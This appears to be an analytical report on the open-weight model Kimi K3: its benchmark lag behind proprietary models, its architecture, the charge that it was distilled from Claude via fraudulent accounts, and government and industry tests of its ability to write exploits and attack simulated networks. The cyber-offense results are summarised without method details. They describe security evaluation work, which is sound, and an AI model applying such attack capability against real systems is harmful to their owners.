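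Many tests had never included all the important models, so some of the time gaps could have been measured from or to the wrong model. Claude Opus 4.7 chose which measurements to keep, and the researchers sometimes overruled it, always to include more data. Other researchers might have kept a different set.

Open-weight models lag further behind on private tests than on public ones. If their developers train on public questions more than other developers do, the public tests will make their models look closer to proprietary ones than they are. But the private tests may exaggerate the lag. To protect their questions, several of the testers ran open-weight models through outside hosts, which sometimes run them badly. The private tests also lean towards abstract reasoning, where open-weight models may be weaker. Some of the tests were also not fully private. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath,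 a set of very hard mathematics problems, which could have inflated proprietary models' scores.

K3 does not fit the pattern well, because it trailed Opus 5 by about the same amount on private and public tests of office work. The gap of 8 to 10 months is for earlier open-weight models, on tests that mostly measure other skills.

The study found that the gap has grown since January 2025, which seems to contradict yaroslavvb's record, in which it has shrunk since December 2024. Much of the difference comes from the starting points, two DeepSeek models released less than four weeks apart. Yaroslavvb's record starts with V3, when the gap on the Intelligence Index was at its widest. The study measures growth from R1, when open-weight developers had just copied the new reasoning technique unusually fast. R1's lag was only 1.1 months on Epoch's September scores, and no major open-weight model since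 has matched that on the same scale.

### Why the answers differ

Under the same definition, K3's lag was 37 days on the Intelligence Index and 4.4 months on the ECI. The difference comes from a few close rankings, because small changes of order near the top move the matching date by months. K3 scored one point above Opus 4.8 and two above GPT-5.5 on the Intelligence Index, but 0.4 points below Opus 4.8 and 1.3 below GPT-5.5 on the ECI.

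The order differs because the two indexes use different tests. Agent and coding tests made up 58% of the Intelligence Index's weight in version 4.1, and K3 is strong at both. The ECI includes more mathematics and reasoning. In Epoch's first results, K3 still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old, on FrontierMath. In scaling01's view, the Intelligence Index measures everyday usefulness rather than general ability. That description is reasonable, and it means the short lag is more relevant to office work than to research.

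The two composites otherwise agree closely. Using the general relationship between them, scaling01 converted K3's index score of 57 into an ECI score of 158.3, one point above Epoch's September figure. But a one-point difference in ECI at this level corresponds to several weeks of lag.

The choice of scale also affects forecasts. In July, scaling01 extended the trends and projected that Chinese models would overtake American ones on the Intelligence Index in late 2027, but never on the ECI. Both forecasts assume that the recent pace continues. The first is close to worthless as a prediction because it also relies on an index whose tests and weights Artificial Analysis has since changed several times.

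Scores for single tests, as in the 17-test study, tend to produce the longest lags. In a composite, K3's strength in long documents can make up for its weakness in expert questions. When the lag is measured separately for each test, it keeps growing on the weak ones until the model catches up. An open-weight model can match last month's frontier on average and still lack a skill that proprietary models had a year ago.

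In general ability, K3 was most plausibly four to six months behind proprietary models at launch. The ECI's direct match, its trend line and thezvi's judgement all fall within that range, although thezvi had seen an early ECI result, so that judgement isn't independent. An estimate of five weeks is fair only for the mix of work in version 4.1, and even there it depends on K3's one-point lead over Opus 4.8.

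### Models that the public could not use

All these lags are measured from the day a proprietary model went on sale. Developers finish models before releasing them, and sometimes delay the release. If proprietary developers hold back their best models for longer than open-weight developers do, these lags understate their lead.

The clearest case before K3 is Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to selected organisations, through a security programme called Project Glasswing. According to scaling01, Anthropic employees had been able to use a version since 24 February. scaling01 estimates the model's ECI score at 161 (90% interval 158 to 166), which is above K3's score and close to Fable 5's.

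Counting Mythos Preview lengthens K3's lag on the Intelligence Index much more than its lag on the ECI. Artificial Analysis has no score for Mythos Preview on version 4.1, but a model about as capable as Fable 5 would very probably have reached 57. K3's lag on the Intelligence Index would then be 100 days from the April announcement, or 142 days from the first internal use in February, instead of 37. On the ECI, the April date makes no difference because GPT-5.4 Pro had passed K3's score a month earlier, and the February date lengthens the lag only from 4.4 months to 4.7. The longer ECI estimate hardly depends on whether held-back models count, which is another reason to trust it.

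The projected lag is longer still. Based on the Chinese trend on the ECI, scaling01 expected a Chinese model to reach 161 around March 2027, 11 months after the Mythos Preview announcement, with a range of roughly 9 to 14 months. Moonshot's own trend was faster and pointed to late December 2026. K3.1 Pro's results on the Intelligence Index suggest that Moonshot may have reached that level sooner, though that index is not the ECI.

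In July, scaling01 also speculated that Anthropic and OpenAI had already finished training Fable 5.1 and GPT-6, and that nobody would have talked about China catching up if both models had been available. Both came out within two months and widened the gap by about two points beyond the effect of the change in tests. That is much less than scaling01 had suggested by predicting "entirely different beasts".

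Calling the public lag a lower bound also assumes that American laboratories hold finished models at least as long as open-weight developers do. Moonshot had K3 before releasing it, and DeepSeek and Z.ai may have unreleased models too. If both sides waited equally long, the delays would cancel out. American laboratories probably wait longer because they do more safety testing, which scaling01 thinks could add about a month. Open-weight developers have a reason to release quickly, since each new record brings attention only until the next proprietary launch. But Moonshot has not said when it finished training K3, so we can only guess how large the hidden part of the lag is.

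## Where Kimi K3's ability comes from: design, scale and the distillation charge

Moonshot attributes K3's ability to a very large network, a more efficient design and better training. On 22 July, six days after the launch, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Claude Fable 5, which means training it on Fable 5's outputs. Those outputs can't explain K3's size or design, and Fable 5 came out too late to shape most of K3's training, but its outputs could have contributed to the last stages.

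### Kimi Delta Attention

K3 is a transformer, the kind of network behind almost all large language models. Text passes through a stack of 93 layers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately.

In full attention, the model stores a key and a value for every token so far in a cache. The key works like a label, and the value holds the content. For each new token, the model compares a query with all the stored keys and averages the values, giving the most weight to the best matches. This keeps every token accessible, but the cache grows with the text. Doubling the text's length also quadruples the number of comparisons.

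Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) replaces the cache with a memory of fixed size, a grid of numbers that the model updates at each token. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) sets out the update in steps. Here M is the memory, and k, v and q are the new token's key, value and query:

faded memory = M × D(α)
prediction = faded memory × k
error = v − prediction
new M = faded memory + β × error × kᵀ
output = new M × q

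D(α) holds a separate fading rate for each channel of the memory, and β sets how strongly the model writes to it. Both depend on the token.

Suppose a memory has two channels that hold 10 and 4. Multiplying them by their fading rates, 0.9 and 0.5, leaves 9 and 2. The new token has a value of 5 and a key that points only to the first channel. The memory predicts 9, so the error is −4. With β at 0.5, the model corrects half of the error, which lowers the first channel to 7 and leaves the second at 2. A cruder method that added the new value would leave 14 in the first channel, a mixture of old and new content.

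KDA extends Gated DeltaNet, which uses one fading rate for a whole attention head (one of several attention units working in parallel in a layer). KDA instead uses separate rates, so it can keep a name from the start of a document while clearing the details of the last sentence.

Each KDA head has a memory of 128 by 128 numbers, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. An ordinary attention head of the same width stores 128 numbers for each token's key and 128 for its value, and would fill that space after 64 tokens. K3 accepts about a million tokens, so KDA has to discard a great deal.

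In a small experiment in *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a model with a fixed memory of 64 numbers failed at exact recall 99.4% of the time. Adding one layer of full attention eliminated the errors.

K3 therefore uses KDA in 69 layers and full attention in the other 24. One full-attention layer follows every three KDA layers, and an extra one comes at the end. The full-attention layers compress their keys and values before storing them, a technique that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced.

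Moonshot first tested this mixture in a model with 48 billion parameters. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares that model with a version that used only full attention and was trained with the same recipe. The mixture did better on all the paper's tests and produced text up to six times as fast with a million tokens of input. It also cut the cache by up to 75%, because three quarters of the layers no longer need a growing cache.

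Researchers outside Moonshot have also found KDA useful. In *Complex KDA*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.3 billion parameters and found that their extended version of KDA performed about as well as the standard one and better than ordinary transformers. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that switching from Gated DeltaNet to KDA raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 percentage points in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters. All of these models were roughly 200 to 2,000 times smaller than K3, so the results support the design but don't show how much it helped K3.

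K3 also needed a change that made KDA faster to train. To process many tokens at once, the software divides by the accumulated fading. In the original version, that number could become so small that the division overflowed the chip's low-precision arithmetic, so part of the work had to run on a slower path. K3 keeps the logarithm of the fading rate at or above −5, so each channel keeps at least 0.7% of its content at each step. Over a block of 16 tokens, the logarithm of the accumulated fading can't fall below −80, which is just within the range the chips can handle, according to Oratis' study notes on Moonshot's technical report. All the work can then run on the fast path.

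### Attention Residuals

KDA carries information between tokens. Attention Residuals (AttnRes) carry it between layers. In an ordinary transformer, the input to each layer is a running total of everything before it:

input = e + d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ

Here e is the token's starting representation, and each d is the output of one earlier layer. All the outputs have equal weight, so by the last layer of a 93-layer network, each is one of 93 terms in a growing sum. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, call this effect dilution. Their remedy is to learn the weights:

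input = w₀e + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ

The weights come from the same kind of matching as in attention. Each layer has a learned query. The model compares it with every earlier output to get a score for each, then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. If three earlier outputs score 2, 0 and 0, their weights are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The query is fixed after training, but the weights still vary from token to token because the earlier outputs do, as the formula in *Depth Memory* (2026) shows.

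Keeping every layer's output would take a lot of memory and communication between chips. K3 reduces both by grouping its layers into seven blocks of 12 and one of nine. A layer can draw on the starting representation, the summed output of each finished block and the partial sum from its own block.

In Moonshot's experiments, this block version performed as well as an ordinary network trained with 1.25 times as much compute, so it needs 20% less compute for the same performance. Raschka reports in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that AttnRes adds about 4% overhead to training. If Moonshot's comparison leaves out that overhead, the net saving is about 17%.

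Moonshot also trained two 48-billion-parameter models on 1.4 trillion tokens, identical except that only one used AttnRes. The results in *Attention Residuals* favour AttnRes on every test listed, but most gains are small. Scores rose from 73.5 to 74.6 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and from 59.1 to 62.2 on HumanEval, a coding test. The largest gain was on GPQA Diamond, from 36.9 to 44.4. That test has only 198 questions, so the gain amounts to about 15 more correct answers, and some of it could be chance.

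*Delta Attention Residuals* (Luo, Cai and Hu, 2026) reports an outside attempt to reproduce AttnRes, which helped a model with 220 million parameters but made models with 1 billion and 7.6 billion parameters worse than models without it. In the largest model, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 17.43 to 18.58.

This is weaker evidence against Moonshot than it appears. Luo and colleagues had no access to Moonshot's code, so they wrote their own version. In it, each layer draws on running totals, whereas in the formula above each layer draws on the separate layer outputs. Their proposed improvement, which uses those outputs or sums of them over a block, beat the ordinary network at every size. They also trained their largest model on only about 1.3 billion tokens, a thousandth of what Moonshot used in its test.

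### The latent mixture of experts

About 98% of K3's parameters are in its experts, the small sub-networks that do most of the feed-forward work. All but one of the 93 layers have 896 of them. For each token, a layer works as follows:

1. A router scores the token against all 896 experts and picks 16.
2. The layer compresses the token from 7,168 numbers to 3,584. The shorter version is called latent.
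3. The 16 experts process the latent version, and the layer adds up their results, weighted by the router's scores.
4. The layer expands the total back to 7,168 numbers.
5. It adds the output of two shared experts, which process every token at full width.

Compression halves the size of each expert and the amount of data sent between chips. Moonshot could therefore use about twice as many experts without increasing their total size or the data traffic. Raschka describes the design as essentially the one in Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, another open-weight model.

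With so many experts, some can be overloaded while others sit idle. The usual remedy is a penalty during training, which is hard to tune at this scale. Moonshot instead adjusts each expert's scores so that all experts receive an equal share of the tokens. Each token goes to 16 of the 896 experts, so an equal share of a million-token batch is about 17,900 tokens, or 1.8%. Moonshot calculates the adjustment from the distribution of scores so that about 1.8% of tokens exceed each expert's cut-off. DeepSeek's earlier method changed the adjustment by a fixed amount at each step, so it lagged when the load changed quickly.

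A second problem is that numbers can grow too large in a long chain of calculations. K3's experts limit each intermediate value to between −100 and 100, according to the newsletter ArXivIQ's summary of the technical report.

The expert count also explains an early mistake in the press. The July article in The Batch, *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, gave an estimate of 50 billion active parameters, and 50 billion is exactly what you get by multiplying the total by the share of experts in use:

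2.8 trillion × 16/896 = 50 billion

The figure is about right for the experts alone. Each has about 33 million parameters, so 16 in each of 92 layers come to 49 billion. Every token also passes through the attention layers, the shared experts and the steps that compress and expand it, which add about 55 billion more. *Kimi K3: Open Frontier Intelligence*, the technical report Moonshot published on 27 July, gives the total per token as 104 billion. The programmer Tim Rots, who rebuilt the design from the report, got the same total.

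### Scale and efficiency

K3 had more total parameters than any other open-weight model when it was released. The table compares it with Moonshot's earlier K2 and DeepSeek's largest model, using figures from ArXivIQ and from genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*.

| Open-weight model | Total parameters | Active per token | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.78 trillion | 104.2 billion | 3.7% |
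| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 3.1% |

Alibaba, which has invested in Moonshot, announced a 2.4-trillion-parameter model three days after K3's launch and promised to release its weights. Most other open-weight models had stayed near one trillion parameters. Moonshot argues in its report that open-weight developers had improved later training but neglected model size, and that they would fall further behind if they kept improving training without making their models larger.

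Moonshot says K3 scales about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2 overall. This probably means that K3's recipe needs 40% of the compute K2's would need to reach the same result in initial training. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* describes this as 2.5 times more intelligence per unit of compute, which makes the gain sound larger than it is, because each further improvement in a language model takes much more compute than the last.

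AttnRes could account for a factor of 1.25 of the 2.5, which would leave a factor of two for KDA, the experts, the training method and better data. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison without Moonshot's data.

The extra scale matters at least as much. Training compute is roughly proportional to active parameters times training tokens, and K3 has 3.2 times as many active parameters as K2. If both had trained on the same number of tokens, K3 would have used 3.2 times the compute, and the efficiency gain would make that equivalent to about eight times K2's compute. On that assumption, a big improvement over K2 is unsurprising, even without help from another company's model.

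Size and design don't fully explain K3's ability. GLM-5.3 matched K3's index score in August after Z.ai trained an existing network further. Kimi K3.1 Pro then scored 11 points more than K3 on version 4.3.2 of the index, although it has the same number of layers and still uses KDA in 69 of them. According to Raschka, the main change was in the other 24 layers, which now look up at most 2,048 selected tokens at a time. That change saves computation but is unlikely to add much ability. Most of the 11 points probably came from training, which is the part of K3's development that outsiders can see least.

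### Training data and reinforcement learning

In pre-training, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that the model was pre-trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, and the Kimi K2.5 report describes further training on about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images. Moonshot has described K3's pre-training procedure but hasn't released the data. It trained the model on text and images together and increased the input length in four stages from 8,000 tokens to a million.

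Moonshot trained K3's image-processing part from scratch, although the usual practice is to start from an existing model. The existing model it tried caused repeated instabilities, and the new one performed just as well.

After pre-training, Moonshot trained K3 on worked examples (supervised fine-tuning) and then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. Moonshot ran the reinforcement learning separately for three kinds of work (general, agentic and coding) at three levels of reasoning effort, which produced nine specialised models. It then merged their skills into one model by having K3 write answers and rewarding it for matching what the relevant specialist would have written.

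The tasks ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers in which the model could use tools without doing damage. Moonshot created 51.2 million of them for training and testing, according to genaiassembling. The software could pause a sandbox and restore it in 49 milliseconds, which is useful when a task takes hours.

K3's reinforcement learning fits the pattern of its scores. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the result, as it can in coding, tool use and database changes. K3 was close to Opus 5 on terminal work, and it beat Fable 5 on the July banking test. It was weaker on expert questions, which depend more on knowledge from pre-training.

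Late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's work on optimising low-level chip code, according to Moonshot's launch post.

### How distillation works

In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model. In the classic form, the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next word. After "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give Canberra 97% and Sydney 2%, which carries more information than the single word "Canberra". Developers need access to the teacher's probabilities to do this, so they can use their own models or open-weight ones as teachers. Moonshot merged its nine specialists this way, and nobody objects to that.

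Moonshot is accused of a cruder form of distillation. Customers of a service such as Claude receive finished text, usually with the intermediate reasoning hidden or summarised. A developer can send the service millions of prompts and use the replies as worked examples to fine-tune its own model. It can also have the service grade that model's attempts or write practice tasks for it. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude's outputs to train competing models.

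In 2025, DeepSeek showed how much distillation can improve smaller models. For its paper *DeepSeek-R1*, the company fine-tuned several of them on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its reasoning model R1. One of these models, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics competition. The same base model trained with reinforcement learning instead of distillation solved only 47%, and its training took far more compute.

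The limits of distillation are just as well documented. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters at first found these models about as good as ChatGPT. But on tests of knowledge and skill, fine-tuning had closed little or none of the gap, except on tasks that the examples covered heavily. The models had learned ChatGPT's style much better than its substance. The paper concludes that a stronger base model would help more than additional imitation.

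Distillation can therefore teach a capable base model to plan, use tools and lay out its reasoning. It transfers broad factual knowledge poorly, because a few million answers cover only a small part of the teacher model's knowledge. It also can't provide a network design or the ability to train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

### The charge and the response

K3 threatened American companies' prices as well as their standing. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), published on launch day, said Moonshot's prices, well below those of the premium models, raised questions about how long American laboratories could keep theirs up. Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 six days later, and the Treasury secretary threatened sanctions.

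| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 October 2025 | Moonshot publishes Kimi Delta Attention |
| February 2026 | Anthropic accuses Moonshot of distilling earlier Claude models |
| 16 March | Moonshot publishes Attention Residuals |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, which is later off the market for a time |
| 16 July | Moonshot launches Kimi K3 |
| 22 July | Kratsios makes the charge about Fable 5 |
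| 24 July | Nvidia's chief executive shares an open letter in defence of open models |
| 27 July | Moonshot releases K3's weights and technical report |

Anthropic had accused Moonshot before. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published in February, it wrote that Moonshot and two other Chinese developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 3.4 million of those exchanges to Moonshot and said they focused on agent work, coding and vision.

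That would be enough data to shape a model's later training, but not to replace its pre-training. The collection has more than four times as many examples as DeepSeek's experiment, and its focus matches K3's strengths. But if an exchange averaged 5,000 tokens, the whole collection would come to 17 billion tokens, about 0.1% of what K2 trained on.

The February accusation makes the July one more believable, because it suggests that Moonshot had the means and the willingness. But it isn't evidence about Fable 5, which came out more than three months later. Anthropic also competes with Moonshot, although it runs the service and has logs that nobody else can see.

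Moonshot's technical report came out five days after Kratsios' statement. Genaiassembling reads it as describing nine specialist models that Moonshot built itself, which accounts for the teachers in the last stage. That doesn't establish where the worked examples for the supervised stage came from, and text from Claude would most naturally have entered at that stage.

Moonshot released the weights despite the threat of sanctions. Sanctions could cut the company off from American customers and suppliers, but they can't remove copies that people have already downloaded. American industry was also divided. In an open letter of 24 July, 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and IBM, urged Congress not to restrict open models prematurely. Some signatories had commercial interests too, since Nvidia sells chips to developers of every kind and Meta has released open-weight models of its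 own.

### The timeline

Only 37 days separated the releases of Fable 5 and K3, and Fable 5 was unavailable for some of those days. Pre-training alone would have taken up most of that time. Training K3 on as many tokens as K2 would require about 10²⁵ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token. That would take 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips four weeks at 40% of their top speed. Moonshot would still have had to fine-tune the model, train nine specialists, merge them and test the result.

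K3's base model must therefore have existed, or been well advanced, before anyone outside Anthropic and its partners could use Fable 5. K3's two best-known design features were public months earlier. These dates rule out the claim that K3 was "built by distilling" Fable 5, if that means K3's basic ability came from Fable 5.

They don't rule out a smaller role. A developer with enough accounts can collect a million replies in days, and fine-tuning on them is quick compared with pre-training. Even so, the schedule would have been tight, because Moonshot did supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. If the worked examples came from Fable 5, Moonshot then had to train all nine specialists and merge them within about five weeks. It would have been easier to use Fable 5 late in the process, to grade answers or repair particular weaknesses.

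Older Claude models fit the dates much better, because Moonshot could have collected their outputs throughout K3's development. Anthropic's February accusation concerns this kind of collection. Distillation from older models is the most plausible version of the charge, but Kratsios made a different one.

### What K3's scores suggest

The Decoder points out that K3's weak results in cybersecurity and mathematics could be a sign of distillation. A model trained on another model's outputs tends to do well on the kinds of task those outputs covered and worse elsewhere. K3's deficit on Humanity's Last Exam fits this pattern, as does its improvement when it could use a search tool, since distillation transfers broad knowledge poorly.

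The same weaknesses would appear in a model trained without Claude's output, so they don't show whether distillation caused them. Moonshot aimed its reinforcement learning at general, agentic and coding work, and such training adds little expert knowledge. Earlier Kimi models, trained before Fable 5 existed, were also stronger in some areas than others.

The office results are evidence against simple imitation. On AA-Briefcase, K3's analysis was rated about level with Fable 5's, but its presentation was rated below that of the older Opus 4.8. In the 2023 study, by contrast, the student models had convincing style but weak substance. If K3 had simply imitated Fable 5 on office tasks, the layout of its documents should have improved before its analysis did.

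K3 also beat Fable 5 on 13 of the 33 text-based tests in Moonshot's table, including tool use and long documents. Training a model to copy another model's answers rarely makes it better than the model it copies. Reinforcement learning can, because it rewards the model for solving the task rather than for matching another model's answers. So K3's training added at least something that Fable 5's outputs didn't contain.

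Even a direct trace of Claude in K3's answers would be hard to interpret, because people post Claude's text and code online, and a developer that trains on web pages picks some of it up unintentionally. Anthropic's account logs and Moonshot's training data would be far better evidence about distillation than any test score.

K3's general ability most likely comes from Moonshot's own pre-training and design, and its skill as an agent most likely comes mainly from reinforcement learning. Outputs from Claude may well have given the reinforcement learning a better starting point. How much they contributed is unknown, but K3 would still have improved on K2 without them.

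### Following and passing

If open-weight models depended on distillation, each would trail the proprietary model it learned from by at least the time needed to collect that model's answers and train on them. Proprietary companies could lengthen the lag by blocking suspicious accounts or delaying public access to their best models.

If K3's ability comes from scale and design, nothing in principle stops an open-weight model from taking the lead. The obstacles would be computing power and money. Moonshot was short of computing power in July, when it had to pause new subscriptions. Its design won't easily give it a lasting lead either, because the company publishes it. Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash already uses KDA, and Anthropic and OpenAI can adopt whatever works while keeping their own methods private. Other open-weight developers benefit more from Moonshot's openness. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*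 notes that Moonshot released much of its training software along with the weights. Anyone with the weights can also distil K3 in the classic way, by training another model on its full output probabilities.

A lab can also combine distillation with its own advances. It can imitate an existing model to reach that model's level with fewer resources, then use reinforcement learning to go beyond it on tasks where a program can check the answers. Open-weight models could then pass proprietary ones on some tasks while trailing them on others.

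In October, K3.1 Pro led every other model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which is graded by programs, so it had no better public model to copy for those tasks. It was still far behind Opus 5.5 on expert questions.

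## Whether the closeness extends to hacking, and what open weights do to safeguards

Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by much more at hacking than on the Intelligence Index. In July it scored 32% on a test of exploiting software flaws, while those models averaged 76%. The difference looks smaller when measured in months, because open-weight models have trailed by roughly four to seven months in hacking, not much more than K3's lag in general ability.

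### The British and American tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test advanced AI models. They published a joint assessment of K3 on 23 July (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), a week after the model's launch and four days before Moonshot released the weights. They called it preliminary because K3's hosting arrangements had allowed them to run only some of their tests.

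The first test was ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in other software. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far it gets towards a working exploit for each. The test grades 16 capabilities, according to TechInformed, from reaching the faulty code up to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

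The second test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps in a fixed order and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, and K3 had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

The table combines the institutes' results with the exact ExploitBench percentages from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

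| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% on average |
| Arbitrary code execution, out of 41 tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks, out of 10 attempts | 1 | none reported | 6 and 7 for the most capable models |

K3 did not achieve code execution on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, so its score consists entirely of credit for partial progress. This is unlikely to be bad luck, since even a model with a true success rate of 7% would fail all 41 tasks only about one time in 20. The US models succeeded on 49%.

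One completed network attack in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, so the average step reached is a better measure. The institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directs it and gives it initial access. Real networks are usually harder to attack than the simulated one, which had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a path to the end built in by its designers.

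### Which American models the institutes tested

The institutes' text doesn't name the US models, and Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, also describes them as unnamed. But an earlier CAISI report on GLM-5.2 named Claude Opus 4.8 as a public model with greater cyber ability.

Opus 5 was almost certainly not among them. Anthropic released it the day after the assessment appeared, and the institutes write that the US models they tested had publicly available versions. Their chart of progress over time also stops at K3's release. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest public models on the index at the time, are natural guesses.

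The 76% is therefore not Opus 5's score, and the 44-point gap can't be compared directly with the three-point gap on the index. The institutes also chose their comparison models for their hacking ability, which makes the 44-point gap wider than it would be against a model chosen for general ability.

### Irregular's tests of a self-hosted copy

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, ran K3 on its own hardware after the weights came out, so its results don't depend on Moonshot's service. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes three sets of tests, each harder than the last.

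K3 did well on the first set, which has self-contained technical tasks. The second set, CyScenarioBench, requires a model to carry an attack through several stages and systems. K3 was the first open-weight model in Irregular's testing to solve one of its challenges. GLM-5.2 had often completed the early stages but never finished one. The third set is open-ended research into flaws in real software, where K3 made progress but had no confirmed successes.

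The article gives no success rates, so it doesn't show how large K3's improvement was. It does report that every publicly tested model scored zero on CyScenarioBench at the end of 2025, and that closed models began to solve challenges in early 2026. K3 began to solve them about four to six months after the closed models did.

### The lag in months

In July, the British institute AISI published its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail the frontier in cyber capabilities. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The estimate covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but not K3.

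The shorter figure comes from 70 narrow tasks, which range in difficulty from beginner level to work for a specialist with more than ten years' experience. On these tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models that were four months older. The longer figure comes from a simulated network called The Last Ones, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI trusts the second comparison less because it has fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks. It also thinks its tests slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to improve their performance.

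K3 got six steps further than GLM-5.2 on the same network, so it had passed the level that Opus 4.5 set in November 2025, less than eight months before K3's launch. Together with Irregular's date, this makes a lag of about half a year plausible for K3, though neither source gives an estimate of the lag.

In October, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 trailed closed models in cyber capabilities by six to seven months. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) uses a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index built from cybersecurity tests. The scores appear in *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

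| Model | Released in 2026 | Cyber ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 (open weights) | August | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 | April | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April, to selected organisations | 165 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | by October | 171 |

Epoch appears to have measured the lag back from October, when it published the finding, rather than from GLM-5.3's launch. A score of 160 falls between those of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so the closed frontier passed it in March or April, six to seven months before October. But Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 113 days after GPT-5.5 came out. The D − T definition used for the general indexes therefore gives a lag of 3.7 months, or a little over four when measured to the release of the weights. Epoch's finding is not evidence that the lag had grown since AISI's estimate in July. Mantell and Stewart also warn that some of the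 scores rest on only a few tests.

The newest result, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026), compares K3's successor with Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger security measures. Mythos 5 came out in June, and Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro in October and released its weights in November, so the lag was roughly four to five months. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held while open-weight models have become more capable.

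### Why K3 was further behind here than on the index

A recent jump in the closed models' performance explains the size of the gap better than anything peculiar to K3. AISI counts the gains from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April among the largest it has seen since it began testing in 2023. K3 was about half a year behind, which is an ordinary lag, but the difference in scores was unusually large because those gains came within that period.

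K3 also lacked some of the skills involved. Irregular attributes the remaining difference less to security knowledge than to reliability, meaning the ability to keep a long operation coherent, recover from setbacks and turn partial progress into a result. K3 completed only one network attack, which fits that explanation. AISI cautions that a model that stalls on a simulated network may lack either the security skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long task, and that the record of its steps doesn't show which.

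A comparison with ordinary command-line work suggests that the weakness went beyond hacking. On ExploitBench, the US models' odds of success were about seven times K3's:

0.762 / 0.238 = 3.20
0.322 / 0.678 = 0.475
3.20 / 0.475 = 6.7

The same calculation for Opus 5 and K3 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 also gives 6.7, compared with only 1.4 on the easier edition used in August. The match is partly a coincidence, since the tests and the American models differ, and ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress. But K3 fell behind by a similar amount on both kinds of difficult technical work, and the August index contained little work that hard.

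The index gave hacking very little weight in any case. Version 4.1.1 had no separate test of it, only some security tasks within Terminal-Bench. If ExploitBench had made up 10% of the index, with the other tests shrunk to fit, and Opus 5 had matched the US average, its lead over K3 would have been about seven points instead of three:

0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 44 = 7.1

The index's weights explain why it didn't reveal K3's weakness in hacking, but not why K3 had that weakness. The Decoder's distillation theory could explain it, because Anthropic's safety filters block advanced requests for help with hacking, and a model trained on Claude's answers would therefore have seen few examples of such work. As with K3's other weak subjects, Moonshot's own choice of training tasks would explain the weakness equally well.

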